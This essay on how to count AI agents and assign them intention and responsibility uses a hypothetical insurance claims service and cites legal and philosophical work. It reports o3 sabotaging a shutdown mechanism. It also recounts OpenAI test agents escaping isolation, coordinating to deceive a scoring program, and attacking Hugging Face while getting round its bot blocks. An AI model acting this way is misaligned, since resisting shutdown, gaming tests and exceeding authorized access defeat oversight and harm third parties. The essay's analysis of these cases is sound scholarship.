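The company's brochure might describe the service as a team of five AI agents. In research on multi-agent systems, which is much older than language models, agents are supposed to have autonomy and to interact socially in a structured environment. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that many systems with several language models lack these features and are too simple to be called multi-agent systems.

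The criticism fits the claims service. Its translator never refuses a job, bargains with the rule checker or chooses what to work on. It would be misleading to count five agents, but the service as a whole could still be one. A person is an agent even though their visual system and memory aren't separate agents.

Copies are harder to count than components. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which someone lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, and the eighteen work with models from other companies and an outside service. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. By then some of the models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection. The eighteen might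 be one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

The claims service could raise the same problem. Suppose that 5,400 claims arrive on the day after a storm. The coordinator starts seventeen copies, and each of the eighteen handles 300 claims. The judge can count at least four things:

| What the judge counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Coordinator models | 1 |
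| Running copies of the coordinator | 18 |
| Claim files, each with its own conversation | 5,400 |
| Sets of aims | 1 |

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favors something like the third count. He argues that a person who chats with a language model is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may take turns running the cart, but the customer still has one real cart that keeps its contents. In the same way, Mrs. Lin deals with one correspondent throughout, whichever copy of the coordinator opens her file. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that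 this account deals mostly with the mechanics and leaves out experience. The complaint is fair if the question is who is conscious, but the judge can use the account to say who holds a belief about Mrs. Lin's leak.

Mrs. Lin's correspondent also depends on three different language models. According to Keeling and Street (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks such an arrangement rules out a lasting entity with a mind behind the conversation, so the character people seem to talk to is only their projection. Keeling and Street think a character with a mind could persist even if several models served it. Using several models can't be decisive by itself, since different parts of a brain also take turns contributing to what a person says. It matters more whether the later steps take up the beliefs and aims of the earlier ones, and in her case the file ensures that they do.

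Arbel and colleagues propose counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. They draw on John Locke's view that mental states belong to the same thinker if they interact in the right way, and their proposal doesn't require consciousness. They admit that such bundles are very hard to find in a swarm of copies. In the storm case, for example, the service's beliefs about Mrs. Lin's cabinet don't affect how it handles her neighbor's roof, which suggests 5,400 bundles, but all the files serve the same aims, which suggests one.

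For legal purposes, they think the number of agents we count should depend on the agents' aims. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets blamed for what either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to tell the twins apart. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything, and the law has to treat the two as a single agent.

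Experiments might show how an AI system's aims are divided. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they were also told that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. But the added sentence may simply have made the shutdown sound more serious.

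A cleaner test for the claims service would be to let each coordinator copy improve its own accuracy score by passing hard claims to the others. If the copies do, they have separate aims, and a penalty for one might not change what the others do. If they don't, the judge can treat them as one agent when asking who refuses claims, while still distinguishing 5,400 files when asking who believes what.

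### Who intended the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many real AI agents took part in a project that no person had assigned them. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve because of an oversight by the test's designers, and were looking for ways to cheat.

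OpenAI did not intend the attack. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that the company neither ordered nor foresaw it and found out only after Hugging Face made it public. But OpenAI had some warning that its agents might break the rules, because in late June agents had gained administrator access to one of its internal systems without permission. The company paused some tests, dealt with the problem and restarted on July 7. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report doesn't settle whether the company was careless.

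Levine writes that hundreds of agents adopted a goal "supplied by another AI agent and not by any human." This is roughly how the attack began. The agent that had set up the main message board suggested looking for a way into Hugging Face's restricted data, and another agent found one and shared it. But the reasons the agents gave for joining complicate the picture. Wijk and colleagues had AI models sort the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

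| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Solutions to the exercise, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not check this sorting in detail. If it is roughly right, most of the agents joined the attack to get a passing score, a goal they already had from the test, and not because another agent told them to. Similarly, a salesman who has to meet a target might hear from a colleague that bribery works. If he then decides to bribe someone, the intention is his, even though his manager set the target and his colleague gave him the idea.

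By the same reasoning, many of the individual agents intended the attack, in the functional sense. They took it up for a reason, and when Hugging Face turned some of them away as bots, a number of them looked for ways around this. They often recognized that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

It is less clear whether the group also intended the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) stresses that the 1,200 agents were completely separate, yet were often willing to risk failing their own tasks to help the "collective". The founder of the message board passed its work to another agent that had the same exercise and much more time left. The new agent organized hundreds of others in projects to deceive the scoring program. A group project that continues under a new leader in this way looks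 less like one member's private aim.

But the agents still had interests of their own. One promised to give up its exercise for an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours until another agent pressed it to keep its word. Another canceled its own experiment minutes before finishing because it might have spoiled the result. Compared with the twins, these agents were somewhere between Betty, who cares only about herself, and the pair who don't mind which of them succeeds.

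The group's longer effort to trick the scoring program is a better candidate for a group intention than the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of that effort and lasted only a few days. The agent in charge of much of the wider effort assigned some tasks for the attack, but seemed to lose interest when these turned up nothing useful. The attack faded after many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Something outside the group probably shut them down, so we can't tell whether the group would have kept going after losing only a few leaders.

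### Who is responsible

Intending a harmful act and being responsible for it are different things, since a young child can do the first without the second. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit gave three conditions for holding any agent responsible:

1. The agent faces a choice between options that are better or worse, or right or wrong.
2. It can make moral judgments about the options and has access to the evidence it needs.
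3. It has control over which option it takes.

List applies this approach to AI systems. A system that meets his conditions for agency is a moral agent only if it can also reason about what it ought to do. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are moral agents or someone else has arranged to take on the liability.

The claims service faces morally significant choices, because a wrongful refusal can leave a family without a kitchen. The tests with the notes showed that it also has some control over its decisions. To check its moral judgment, the judge collects 50 claims in which the rules require a refusal that the company's staff consider plainly unfair. In one, the customer had reported the leak in time, but the company's helpline told her to wait. The service refuses 47 of the 50 and refers none to a person. It therefore fails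 the second condition, and the company should answer for the service's refusals.

A service that passed this test would raise the opposite worry, that the company could escape responsibility by blaming the service. Arbel and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, the people who make and use AI systems will prefer ones whose actions are hard to trace back to them. A company might even have a reason to split a decision among more models than it needs, just as some owners hide behind chains of subsidiaries.

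But holding an AI system responsible doesn't have to excuse anyone else. Arbel and colleagues use the example of a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law can punish the employee and also hold the company liable if its managers ordered the crime or could easily have prevented it. Similarly, they want the law to be able to trace each AI action to a person, which they call thin identity, and also to identify the AI agent whose goals led to the action, which they call thick identity. They argue that thick identity is necessary because owners often can't predict or supervise what their agents do.

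Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and every official act would carry a digital certificate identifying the A-corp. The AI systems in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power for their goals, so they would have reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. They say that in the long run each surviving A-corp would behave as a single agent, and nobody would have to settle in advance how many agents it contains.

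This is an ingenious way around the counting problem, but whether it works depends on the AI systems' goals. A fine might not have deterred the agents that gave up their own exercises for the group. An owner could also put very little money into an A-corp and let it take large risks. The proposal allows owners to be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but a victim would still have to show that the owners could have prevented it.

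Similar gaps appear in existing law. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, considers the rule that someone who orders a dog to attack is treated as the attacker. The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI, because it requires the owner to have intended the attack. But if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, the company would automatically have been liable. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that British law may not cover people who negligently or recklessly release a system that can do such harm, since the relevant act dates from 1990.

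Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency, which helps with the worry about people escaping liability. Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's actions, and the law has long granted it to companies without deciding whether they have moral motives. For practical reasons, a legislature could therefore let people sue an AI system, while also keeping its makers and users liable, without claiming that the system is a moral agent.

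Mrs. Lin needs much less than this. The insurance company chose the service, wrote clause 14 and can overrule any refusal, so she shouldn't have to find out which component made a mistake before the company pays her. If the translator got the date of her leak wrong, the company's records may help it recover money from the translator's maker.
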